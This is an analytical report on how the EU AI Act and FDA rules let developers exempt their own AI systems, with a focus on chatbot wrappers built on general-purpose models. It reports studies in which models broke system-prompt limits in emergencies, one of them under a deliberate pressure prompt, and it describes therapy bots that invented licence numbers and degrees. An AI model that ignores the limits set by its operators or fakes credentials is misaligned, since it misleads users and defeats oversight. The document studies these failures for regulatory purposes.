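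Some preparatory tasks are also riskier than they sound. Suppose an immigration office uses software to translate asylum seekers' documents. If it gets a date wrong, the applicant's story may look inconsistent, and an official who can't read the original language has no way to notice the error. The software could therefore change the result without taking part in the decision. A careful developer would conclude that such a system poses a significant risk, but a less careful one could point out that the Act lists translation as an example of preparation.

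### Documentation, registration and correction

A developer that uses Article 6(3) has three kinds of obligation. Under Article 6(4), it must write down its assessment before it puts the system on the market, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask for it. Under Article 49(2), it must register itself and the system in an EU database, most of which is public. (Registrations for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.)

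Under Article 80, if an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system its developer has exempted is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. If the evaluation confirms this, the developer must bring the system into line with the high-risk rules by a deadline or face a fine. The developer can also be fined for classifying the system wrongly in order to avoid those rules. Authorities can use the registration database to decide which systems to check.

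Nobody checks a developer's classification before sale. An authority reviews it only if it suspects an error, and the Act does not require developers to report serious incidents involving exempt systems. The authority will therefore depend on complaints, news reports and whatever developers enter in the database.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have ended registration in that database for systems that developers exempt under Article 6(3). Parliament and the member states kept the registration requirement but shortened the form in the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in late July 2026.

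| | Original Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules for Annex III uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Start of high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Written assessment under Article 6(4) | Required | Required |
| Registration under Article 49(2) | Required | Required |
| Which Article 6(3) condition the system meets | In the database | In the database |
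| Short summary of the developer's reasons | In the database | Removed |
| Member states where the system is available | In the database | Removed |

The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the original form, which shows what the two deleted items were. Without them, the public will be able to see that a developer relied on, for example, the "narrow procedural task" condition, but not why it thought the task was narrow. An authority in Portugal won't be able to tell from the entry whether anyone uses the system there.

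The European Union justified the shorter form as a way to reduce costs without weakening protection. The saving looks very small, because developers must write the full assessment anyway. A summary of it would take perhaps an hour, and they presumably know where they sell their products. Many developers might have pasted in the same few sentences from their lawyers, which would have made the summaries less informative, but an authority that found the same text under 200 different products would have known to check them first.

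The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. It didn't postpone Article 49, but the duty to register depends on a conclusion under Article 6(3), and Article 6(3) doesn't take effect for Annex III systems until December 2027. The database probably won't contain many of these registrations before then.

The later dates also create an exemption based on timing. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it makes a significant change. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The developer will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant, which is fairly easy for a machine with a new motor but harder for a model retrained every few months.

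The omnibus also changed what counts as a safety component, which affects the product route to high-risk status. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or similar purposes no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Without that exception, a developer could take a system out of the high-risk category just by describing its purpose as convenience.

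The Commission's guidelines on classification, which the Act required by February 2, 2026, should also help developers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on May 19, with practical examples. A consultation ran until July 23, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). Even after adoption, the guidelines won't be binding, and a developer could follow them carefully and still lose in court. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, according to one part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

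### How often classifiers agree

Self-classification works only if different developers would classify the same product in roughly the same way. The best-known figures for the AI Act come from appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies use AI. In 2023 it classified 106 AI systems from various business functions under the draft Act and found 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

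The 40% shows how often one group of assessors couldn't decide, though it is sometimes treated as a rate of disagreement. As a rough estimate, if two developers agree on all the clear cases and each toss a coin for every unclear one, they would disagree about 20% of the systems. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.58. That is higher than the 0.32 that Nwe and colleagues measured for health apps, but they had to choose among four tiers instead of two.

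The figures are also out of date because negotiators settled the final form of Article 6(3) after the study. The final text could have raised or lowered agreement. It lets developers release some systems that looked doubtful under the draft, but they must also judge whether a task is narrow or merely preparatory, and whether the system materially influences a decision. In 2026, five experts couldn't agree on a single system, which suggests that classification is still difficult. Software did better in the AI Act benchmark from the same year, but it worked from written scenarios, and a real developer can choose how to describe its product.

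In the United States, the FDA had to reissue its guidance after 23 days because it had left in wording on urgent decisions that no longer matched its new interpretation of the third criterion. The agency now considers urgency only under the fourth criterion. In several examples in the corrected version, however, it still cites both criteria for software that supports urgent decisions, without explaining which problem falls under which criterion. The confusion does little harm in these examples, because the software is classified as a device in all of them, but it could mislead a developer whose product resembles two examples with different outcomes.

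Inconsistent classification matters more than usual when developers classify their own products. The experts and researchers in these tests had no obvious stake in the answer, but a developer facing an unclear case has a financial reason to choose the exemption rather than choose at random. If every developer resolved appliedAI's unclear cases in its own favour, 82% of the systems would avoid the high-risk rules. The developers would agree with each other perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show that the exempt products are safe.

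A better test would have developers and officials classify the same 100 product descriptions, with the developers treating the products as their own. The direction of any disagreement would be more informative than the amount. If the two groups disagreed about 20 products and each chose the exemption for 10 of them, the rules would probably just be vague. If the developers chose it for 18 of the 20, self-interest would be the likelier explanation, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 2,500 tries.

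### Speed and the missing record

Some software would be absurd to review product by product. Programs that warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations meet the FDA's criteria if they show their sources. The warnings have to be updated whenever a drug's official label changes. If each new version had to wait several months for clearance, doctors would be working from old warnings and patients would be less safe. A doctor who doubts a warning can also look up the label. Under the exemption test, review is unlikely to catch a serious hazard, and delay would do a lot of harm. The same is true of software that sorts documents for a European employer.

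Self-classification also saves reviewers' time, and developers know their products better than officials do. These are good reasons to let developers make the first decision, but they don't justify letting developers make it without telling anyone.

In the United States, the developer of excluded software can ask the FDA for an opinion on whether its product is a device, but it doesn't have to tell the agency anything. So there is no official count of how many products use the exclusion, or how many use it wrongly. The FDA also can't audit a random sample of excluded software, because it has no list to sample from. It does have a list for exempt device types, because their makers must register.

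The EU's database will give authorities a list of systems exempted under Article 6(3), from which they can draw a random sample to audit. Suppose it lists 1,000 systems, 100 of which don't qualify for the exemption. An authority that audited 60 at random would find about six of those, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 500. Even a small authority could therefore discover that the exemption was being misused and estimate roughly how often. Without the database, it would have to wait for complaints, which cover only the systems that people noticed.

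The database will have a large gap, though, because developers have to register an exception only if they accept that their system is on the Annex III list. For example, the maker of a tool that summarises job interviews could claim that the tool takes notes and has nothing to do with selecting candidates, and then register nothing. An unscrupulous developer would prefer this argument because it leaves no record, so the systems in the database are likely to be the more honestly classified ones. Authorities would need to audit some unregistered products as well, perhaps starting with the software that large employers and banks buy.

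Penalties could discourage false claims if authorities carry out enough audits. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that misclassification can lead to penalties. For large companies, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If following the high-risk rules costs a developer €200,000 and the developer expects a €1 million fine if caught, a developer who cares only about money will claim the exemption unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. With a €15 million fine, a 1.4% chance would be enough to deter the claim. Small companies face lower maximum fines, so an authority would have to audit them more often to get the same effect.

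The FDA could create a partial record of the tools that developers exempt themselves, without waiting for Congress. It has no authority over software that the law excludes from the definition of a medical device, but it does have discretion over whether to enforce its rules against tools that give a single recommendation. It could exempt those tools from enforcement only if their developers add them to a public list and explain in a paragraph why only one option is clinically appropriate. Preparing an entry would take a developer about an afternoon, and doctors could dispute the explanation before a patient received the wrong treatment.

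## General-purpose models inside narrow applications

The sleep-and-mood chatbot is sold as a companion for better sleep, but its developer probably pays another company for access to a language model that can discuss almost anything, rather than training its own. That would make the chatbot a wrapper application, a product with a narrow stated purpose whose outputs come from a general-purpose AI model.

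A wrapper has four main parts. The model writes the answers. The developer's instructions, which users normally can't see, go to the model before each conversation and specify what role to play and what to avoid. Filters check what the user types and what the model writes, and can block or replace a message. The interface supplies the name, buttons and disclaimer.

An application's instructions, filters and interface make some outputs less likely, but the general-purpose model underneath can still discuss chest pain, drug doses or suicide. A law that sorts products by intended use starts from the developer's stated purpose, so it can miss these capabilities. Developers can also undo much of a sorting rule's benefit by adapting to it, and for an application built on a general-purpose model, they may only need to write a new sentence of marketing.

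### Claims narrower than the product

In March 2024, hundreds of free apps offered to help teenagers and young adults with their mental health, according to Gulf Today's *AI chatbots are here to help with your mental health* (2024). The FDA did not regulate apps such as Earkick, because their makers did not explicitly claim to diagnose or treat a condition.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in January 2026 when it launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can use a person's medical records. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an essay by two students for Harvard's health-law centre, the Petrie-Flom Center, quotes OpenAI's announcement as saying the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But OpenAI also offers the product as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments. Someone who uploads a blood test and asks whether it explains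 their tiredness is asking for something very close to a diagnosis.

A developer can honestly describe an app's purpose as narrow and still give a regulator the wrong idea of its risk. Suppose 100,000 people use a sleep app, and 5,000 of them at some point describe symptoms of a serious illness. Most of the danger is in those 5,000 people's conversations, which an assessment based on the app's stated purpose would not cover.

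### Outputs that cross the line in use

A developer can try to keep a product exempt by telling the model to stay within the rules. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether this works. It used versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 from May and October 2024, so its figures are out of date.

The prompt told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it, because it didn't meet the criteria for a device. To keep that status, the model could only support health professionals with information or recommendations, not replace or direct their judgement. The prompt warned in particular against giving specific diagnoses or treatments in an emergency. A longer version added 48 examples of device and non-device software, copied from the FDA's guidance.

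The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, next for advice on an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and finally pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, giving 25 conversations per model for each prompt.

| Device-like answers | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
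|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The 48 examples did not change the overall rate in emergencies. The researchers meant the plea to make the models break their rules, but it was mostly unnecessary because both models had already broken them when asked plainly.

A device-like answer isn't necessarily harmful. Telling someone to call an ambulance for a cardiac arrest breaks the prompt's rules, but offering only general information, as the rules required, would have been worse. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own table, where Llama-3 suggests aspirin for anaphylaxis, an opioid overdose and a stroke. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or an opioid overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding.

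*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, described such answers as violating the FDA's requirements. "Device-like" is a fairer description, because the guidance isn't binding and neither model's maker offered it for this use. The FDA has since relaxed its policy on single recommendations, though most of the emergency answers would probably still be regulated because of their urgency.

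Users can also take a reviewed product outside its intended use. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt imagine a tool that helps family doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. One doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess instead. When the model answers, the tool is distinguishing between several lung diseases, although its maker assessed only the risks of using it for cancer referrals. The doctor couldn't have made this request to a conventional cancer detector, which has no text box.

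Newer models may follow instructions better, but even rare lapses become numerous in a widely used product. Suppose a wrapper goes outside its exempt use in one conversation in 1,000. A reviewer who tried 100 conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no lapses, but a product with a million conversations a month would have about 1,000 of them a month.

### Tests of ChatGPT Health and other chatbots in 2026

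The first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health came out in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, described the method in a press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The researchers wrote 60 scenarios covering 21 specialties and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who plays down the symptoms. They compared ChatGPT Health's 960 answers with the urgency that three doctors had assigned.

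ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but more than half of its answers about true emergencies advised less urgent care than the doctors did. It also advised overly urgent care in 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The product is supposed to show a suicide-crisis line when a user is at high risk, but the researchers found that this alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

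The headline figure of 51.6% of emergencies under-triaged is much weaker than it sounds, because it represents 33 of 64 answers to only four descriptions, two of asthma attacks and two of a diabetic emergency, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out. ChatGPT Health got one of the four wrong when given the basic version of each description. Six general-purpose models given the same four prompts under-triaged in 8 of 48 answers (17%).

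The answer format also mattered. The original test made the chatbot choose one of four letters. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency letter in none of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. But on the four original descriptions, the under-triage rate rose to 50% when the models answered freely, although each of those answers told the patient to get care the same day.

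Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't retest ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown that it is safe. Two conditions are too few to estimate how often it misses emergencies in general. The team's objections concern the triage scores and don't challenge the finding about suicide alerts, but that finding may also rest on few examples, because the 60 scenarios included only three pairs of mental-health cases.

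A larger test of psychiatric emergencies had better results. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models how soon the person in each of 112 invented cases needed care. The models under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 answers about emergencies (5.5%, 95% CI 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately, and reported high confidence. Of all 786 mistakes, 97% overstated the urgency. Overstating it is less dangerous for any one patient, but sends people to crowded emergency departments unnecessarily.

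Each model in that test received one long message containing every relevant fact, whereas a real user in a crisis will often leave out the most important one. The researchers also tested models with a general instruction, not finished products, so the result describes the model inside a mental-health wrapper better than the wrapper itself.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how many people the errors could affect. Mount Sinai says about 40 million people a day use ChatGPT Health. Medical Brief's *ChatGPT Health fails to ID emergencies* instead gives that figure for health questions across all of ChatGPT, and says the Health feature went to a limited audience at first.

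### Updates that the seller did not make

A supplier can update the model inside a wrapper, which can change the wrapper even if its seller does nothing. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested older and newer models from four families, which gives a rough idea of how much an update can matter.

| Model family | Change in overall accuracy (percentage points) | Change in share of emergencies recognised (percentage points) |
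|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −5.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemini Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Grok | +6.8 | +4.2 |

The new Gemini model was far more accurate overall but recognised slightly fewer emergencies. A seller who saw only the overall score would have welcomed the update. The individual changes in the last column are too small to rely on, since there were only 28 emergency cases and one case moves the figure by 3.6 points. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, a seller would need about 430 emergency cases for each version, which is a lot for a small company with a sleep app.

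A seller can often ask for a fixed version of the model, but only while the supplier offers it. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat a few missing trials in August 2026, Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available on the platform they had used in March. A wrapper that relied on that platform for either model would have had to switch models or platforms.

*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* recommends that hospitals handle model updates somewhat as they handle changes to their lists of approved drugs, with new tests and a traceable approval for each version. The maker of a reviewed device could include planned updates in a predetermined change control plan, but an exempt wrapper has no submission to attach a plan to, and its seller may not know what the model's supplier intends to change.

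### One product, several exempt functions

A developer can also divide a product into functions that each look exempt. The sleep chatbot might have a diary, a tool that summarises the diary, an encyclopedia of sleep disorders, and a tool that suggests questions for the doctor. A user writes that she wakes up gasping. The summary includes the gasping, the encyclopedia describes sleep apnoea, and the last tool suggests asking about a breathing machine. No single function has diagnosed her, but she will reasonably conclude that she has sleep apnoea.

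US law partly addresses this. When one function of a product is a device, the FDA may assess how the product's other functions affect the device function, as the Petrie-Flom Center explains. That power applies only if the product has at least one device function, so it does little about a product in which every function looks exempt.

With a general-purpose model, the boundaries between functions also depend partly on how the functions are described. One model can write the summary, the encyclopedia entry and the questions, and a user can ask for all three in one message. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* draws the boundary according to what the software does with its output. Software that drafts text for a person to sign counts as documentation, but once it enters data into the patient's record or proposes orders, it looks like a device. A regulator can check what software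 does with its output more easily than what a conversation means, though this test would leave the sleep chatbot exempt.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate generative AI devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that functions outside the legal definition of a device should stay outside the framework. This is a fair reading of the law. It would spare harmless features from review and give developers a reason to draw the boundaries between functions carefully.

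### One fault in many products

The exemption test assesses products one at a time, which can lead to serious errors when many of them use the same model. For example, 200 wrappers might each have a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If their failures are independent, it is extremely unlikely that all 200 will fail, but if they all use one model and fail together when it fails, the chance is 1%.

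| | Independent products | Products that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no failures | 13% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 25,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

The two sets are equally bad on average if total harm is just the sum of the harm from each failure, but often it won't be. When one hospital's tool fails, staff can borrow another or call a colleague, but if every tool fails in the same week, there is no working tool to borrow.

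Products built on one shared model will usually have a better record than products that fail independently. Suppose a regulator sees no failures among 200 products in a year. If the products fail independently, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. If a fault in a shared model would make them all fail together, the regulator has in effect watched one product for one year, and the upper bound is 95%.

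Real wrappers fall between these extremes, since their instructions and filters differ. But changing supplier may help less than hoped. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, all eight under-triaged answers to the original prompts concerned the same description of asthma. Each model answered it twice, so at least four of the six models, from at least two of the three suppliers, got it wrong. Similarly, all 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested leaned the same way, towards too much urgency.

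Sharing a model also has an advantage, because the supplier can correct a fault for everyone at once, but someone has to find it first. If each of 200 sellers gets two odd complaints, none of them will think much of it, while anyone who saw all 400 would investigate. Sellers of exempt wellness apps have no duty to report complaints to anyone who could see them together.

### Therapy chatbots and the limits of a disclaimer

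Some researchers think many of these products were never exempt. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that regulators should treat language models with therapy-like functions as medical devices. People who confide in a chatbot that behaves like a therapist will probably rely on it like one, regardless of any disclaimer. *Virtual companions, real responsibility* (EKFZ for Digital Health, 2025), a press release from the group's university, adds that some chatbots impersonate licensed clinicians.

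A reporter for the technology news site 404 Media spent weeks talking to therapy bots on Meta's AI Studio, where users can create their own characters. When the reporter pressed them for credentials, most of the bots made up licence numbers, degrees and private practices. A disclaimer elsewhere on the screen seems unlikely to outweigh these false claims.

Gulf Today reported the industry's reply that chatbots are free, always available and less stigmatized than therapy. These advantages matter a lot to people who can't get a therapist, and a strict rule could leave some of them with nothing. But the reply is weakened by the evidence that the chatbots improve mental health, which was limited in 2024.

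Under a 2021 rule, the FDA can infer a product's intended use from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Some commenters wanted the agency to consider only promotional claims, but it refused because a seller could then avoid regulation with a false label.

The FDA cited court cases to support this position. In one, sellers had labelled synthetic marijuana as incense and "not for human consumption", but the court still treated it as a drug. In another, people sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, and the court determined what the gas was for without relying on a label.

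Under the rule, another purpose doesn't become an intended use merely because a company knows that health professionals use its authorised or exempt device for it. Read literally, this limit protects makers of devices with a lawful medical use and concerns use by professionals. The sleep chatbot has no authorised medical use and its users are members of the public, so the FDA may have more freedom to infer an intended use for it than for a cleared scanner.

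The Petrie-Flom Center's essay treats the absence of safeguards against diagnosis in ChatGPT Health as a design choice that reveals OpenAI's intent. By itself, that reasoning would also apply to a search engine, which lets people look up their symptoms. The case against ChatGPT Health is stronger when it rests on features that a search engine lacks, such as the link to medical records and the offer to explain test results. That legal argument is reasonable, but a court could reject it.

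Even if the argument succeeds, the FDA would infer each product's intended use after people have started using it. That works well for stopping a seller who lies on the label, but it is a slow way to sort hundreds of apps.

### Whether the wrapper makes the model safer

An application built on a general-purpose model can be safer than the model alone, because the developer can replace the text box with a few buttons, supply answers that doctors have checked, or block whole subjects. In Weissman and colleagues' test, Llama-3 began giving device-like answers to four of the questions about preventive care and then replaced each with an apology, probably because a separate filter caught them.

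ChatGPT Health is a less encouraging case, because in one test it was no better at triage than general-purpose models. It gave an acceptable answer 80.0% of the time on the 60 basic scenarios, against 81.8% for the six general-purpose models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested with the same prompts. The scenarios didn't involve stored medical records, which may be where the product helps most. The crisis alert, which OpenAI added to make the product safer, seems to have worked worst when users most needed it.

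The best comparison would put the same questions to purpose-built products and to bare models. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a similar test, in which a researcher posing as a troubled teenager asked ten chatbots to endorse six bad ideas, such as taking a knife to school. Four of the chatbots were built for therapy and two were general-purpose. That gives 24 scores for one group and 12 for the other, so only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance. A convincing comparison would need many more products.

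### The cost of reviewing every wrapper

Reviewing every wrapper would repeat a lot of work. If 200 wrappers use one model and each review costs $100,000, the total is $20 million. If half of each review's cost goes to examining the model itself, almost $10 million pays for answering the same questions again. A shared file on the model could avoid some of this duplication.

Assessing the model alone couldn't replace testing the wrapper. In the asthma experiment, changing only the answer format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0% to 100%. A wrapper that makes the model choose between four buttons could therefore miss emergencies that the same model would recognise in free text, and no assessment of the model alone would reveal this. One thorough assessment of the model, followed by a short test of each finished product, would probably catch more faults per dollar than 200 full reviews.

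The full route is possible, but few developers have tried it. *Blocking the Reflection* reports that in January 2026 only one language-model system for decisions about individual patients, Prof. Valmed, had the legal status of a medical device in the EU.

### Article 25 of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of another company's system so that the system becomes high-risk also becomes its provider, the party that must meet the high-risk rules. This includes general-purpose systems. If a recruitment firm takes a general chatbot and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm takes on all of a provider's duties, even though another company built the chatbot.

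This is a good answer to a seller who blames the supplier. US law has a weaker version in the FDA's 2021 rule, which requires a seller who intends a product for a new use to supply adequate labelling for that use.

The new provider may struggle to comply with the Act. The original supplier normally has to cooperate and provide the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers have an obvious reason to include that restriction in their terms, and the recruitment firm could then have to meet all the duties without much of the information it needs.

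Article 25 also depends on a change of intended purpose, which the Act defines through the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documentation. That leaves less room for inference than the American rule. The case is harder when a manager pastes CVs into a general chatbot and has it rank the applicants. The manager's company has arguably given the chatbot a new purpose and become its provider, but it may never notice. The high-risk rules for recruitment don't apply yet, so nobody knows how authorities will treat such a company.

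### Exploitation and drift

Each of the five mechanisms can be deliberate or accidental, and the two versions may look the same from outside.

| Mechanism | Deliberate exploitation | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow claims | Developer builds a therapist and labels it wellness | Users bring medical questions to a sleep app |
| Outputs in use | Developer leaves out a filter that it knows would work | Model ignores its instructions in an emergency |
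| Updates | Seller moves to a more capable model and keeps the old description | Supplier changes or retires the model |
| Split functions | Lawyers decide where one function ends | Different teams add features over several years |
| Shared fault | Supplier conceals a fault that it knows about | Nobody has tested the case that fails |

The evidence for drift is more direct. Weissman and colleagues tried to keep the models within the rules, but their output still broke them. Differences between model versions have also been measured. But both findings come from simulated cases, so they show that drift can easily happen, not how often it happens in products on sale.

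Deliberate exploitation is well documented for drugs, as the incense cases show, but much less so for AI. Makers of mental-health apps clearly chose wording that kept them outside regulation, but they may have done so as a trick or because they sincerely were offering something less than treatment. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* reported in 2024 that chatbots claiming to give patients medical advice were on sale in the EU, probably illegally. Their sellers made the medical claim openly, so they weren't exploiting an exemption. The invented licence numbers on Meta's platform are also ambiguous, because a model playing a therapist can make up a number without being asked to. The evidence that developers split products on purpose is the weakest.

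A fine can deter a developer who knows what its product does, but it can't do much about an update that the developer hasn't noticed. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman suggested responding to drift with better methods of confining a model to its approved use, or with a new kind of authorisation for general decision support. He said nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across the broad range of uses that such an authorisation would cover.

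Regulators could often distinguish deliberate exploitation of an exemption from unintended drift by reading the developer's hidden instructions to the model. If a product is labeled "wellness" but its instructions include "you are an experienced therapist who treats depression", the developer has written down its intent, and the FDA's rule already lets the agency use a product's design as evidence. If the instructions forbid diagnosis and the model diagnoses people anyway, the product is faulty, and regulators should probably notify the developer before fining it.

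## Sorting by function and monitoring after release

A developer's hidden instructions can show what the developer meant to build, but the finished product that users get may behave differently. In August 2026 the FDA raised the idea of sorting generative AI devices by what they do and how much harm a wrong output could cause. It also asked whether it could accept less evidence before sale if makers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Better sorting would keep more of the dangerous products off the low-risk track, and monitoring would have to catch the rest.

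### The FDA's grid

Both ideas come from the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper, which is more preliminary than draft guidance. The FDA left open whether existing law would let it do what the paper describes. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA issued an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later.

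Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that one axis of the grid is the device's activity, which has four positions. A non-directive function gives information, such as a risk score for future heart trouble. An action-directing function prompts the user to do something, such as seek emergency care. The other two positions are for action-taking functions, which act themselves, such as by prescribing a drug, either under a clinician's supervision or fully autonomously. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

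The consequence can matter more than the activity, judging by the examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy sits low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care sits high, even though the device only supplies information. Among devices that act by themselves, one that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would sit below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

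The FDA would consider more than the wording of an output. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advice can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even without words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The agency would also consider how a conversation might develop, since a chatbot can begin with general information and end with instructions. This would help with the sleep-and-mood chatbot, whose developer can now choose its category by how they describe it. But the grid applies only to software that is already legally a device, and a chatbot sold for wellness probably isn't.

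In the exemption test, the consequence axis corresponds to H, the harm averted by catching a hazard. The activity axis reflects how likely a wrong output is to cause harm, because a supervising doctor may stop it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the usual method for assessing device risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm. However, neither axis covers how often the output is wrong or how many people use the device. A chest-pain chatbot that errs once in 10 conversations would share a square with one that errs once in 10,000. That is reasonable if the square only determines how much testing the maker must do, since nobody knows the error rate before testing. But the square isn't enough to justify an exemption unless even frequent errors would do little harm.

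### Three products on the grid

Going by the FDA's examples, three products might sit as follows.

| Product | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year heart-risk score for doctors | Non-directive | Moderate, with time to check | Adding "start this drug" to the score |
| Sleep-and-mood chatbot | Non-directive for sleep tips, action-directing for symptoms | Limited for sleep tips, severe for chest pain or suicidal thoughts | One message from the user |
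| Program that changes insulin prescriptions once a doctor approves | Action-taking, supervised | Severe | Dropping the approval step |

The heart-risk score and the insulin program are fairly easy to place, but the chatbot fits in several squares at once. Its typical conversation belongs in the mildest square. If the FDA instead placed it by the most dangerous conversation it is likely to have, the same rule would put almost anything with an open text box near the severe end, including a recipe app whose users sometimes mention chest pain.

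A sensible compromise would be to assume the dangerous conversation unless the developer shows that it has confined the model. Some developers can do this. Innolitics describes a product from the company UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation but a fixed protocol sits behind it. (The FDA's parent department later told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device, so it may not count a product built this way.)

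### Objections to the grid

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports a two-axis grid but says this one gives makers and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device. The FDA has explained that a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive, but it hasn't explained what makes advice non-directive. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples. That seems right, given how often the two researchers in Nwe and colleagues' study disagreed about health apps.

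Covington points to larger gaps. The FDA hasn't said how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III, or which generative AI functions are devices. The Chamber would rather keep the grid separate from the classes because it fears that a rough description of risk could become a new classification system without a change in the law. Until the FDA settles these questions, a developer can work out where its product falls on the grid without knowing what the FDA will require.

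The Chamber warns that if a small difference in how a maker describes its device leads to a much larger regulatory burden, makers may design their products to avoid the burden instead of reducing the risk. If the evidence for a non-directive device cost $100,000 and the evidence for an action-directing one cost $2 million, a developer could save $1.9 million by replacing "go to the emergency department now" with "some people with these symptoms seek emergency care". The product would then be in a lower-risk category but more dangerous to someone having a heart attack.

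The Chamber suggests raising the requirements gradually as risk rises. This would work among products that the FDA reviews, but whether a product needs a submission at all would still be a yes-or-no decision. Developers are already designing products to avoid needing one. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". One example may be a generative AI feature that the diabetes company Dexcom added to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024. It gives personal wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it needed no submission.

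### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering tests for devices on the grid that are inspired by how the medical profession evaluates and credentials clinicians, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Examiners can't test a doctor on every patient, so they test a range of skills and then supervise the doctor's early practice. A device would similarly go through benchmarking, which uses large sets of test cases without involving patients, and then clinical confirmation.

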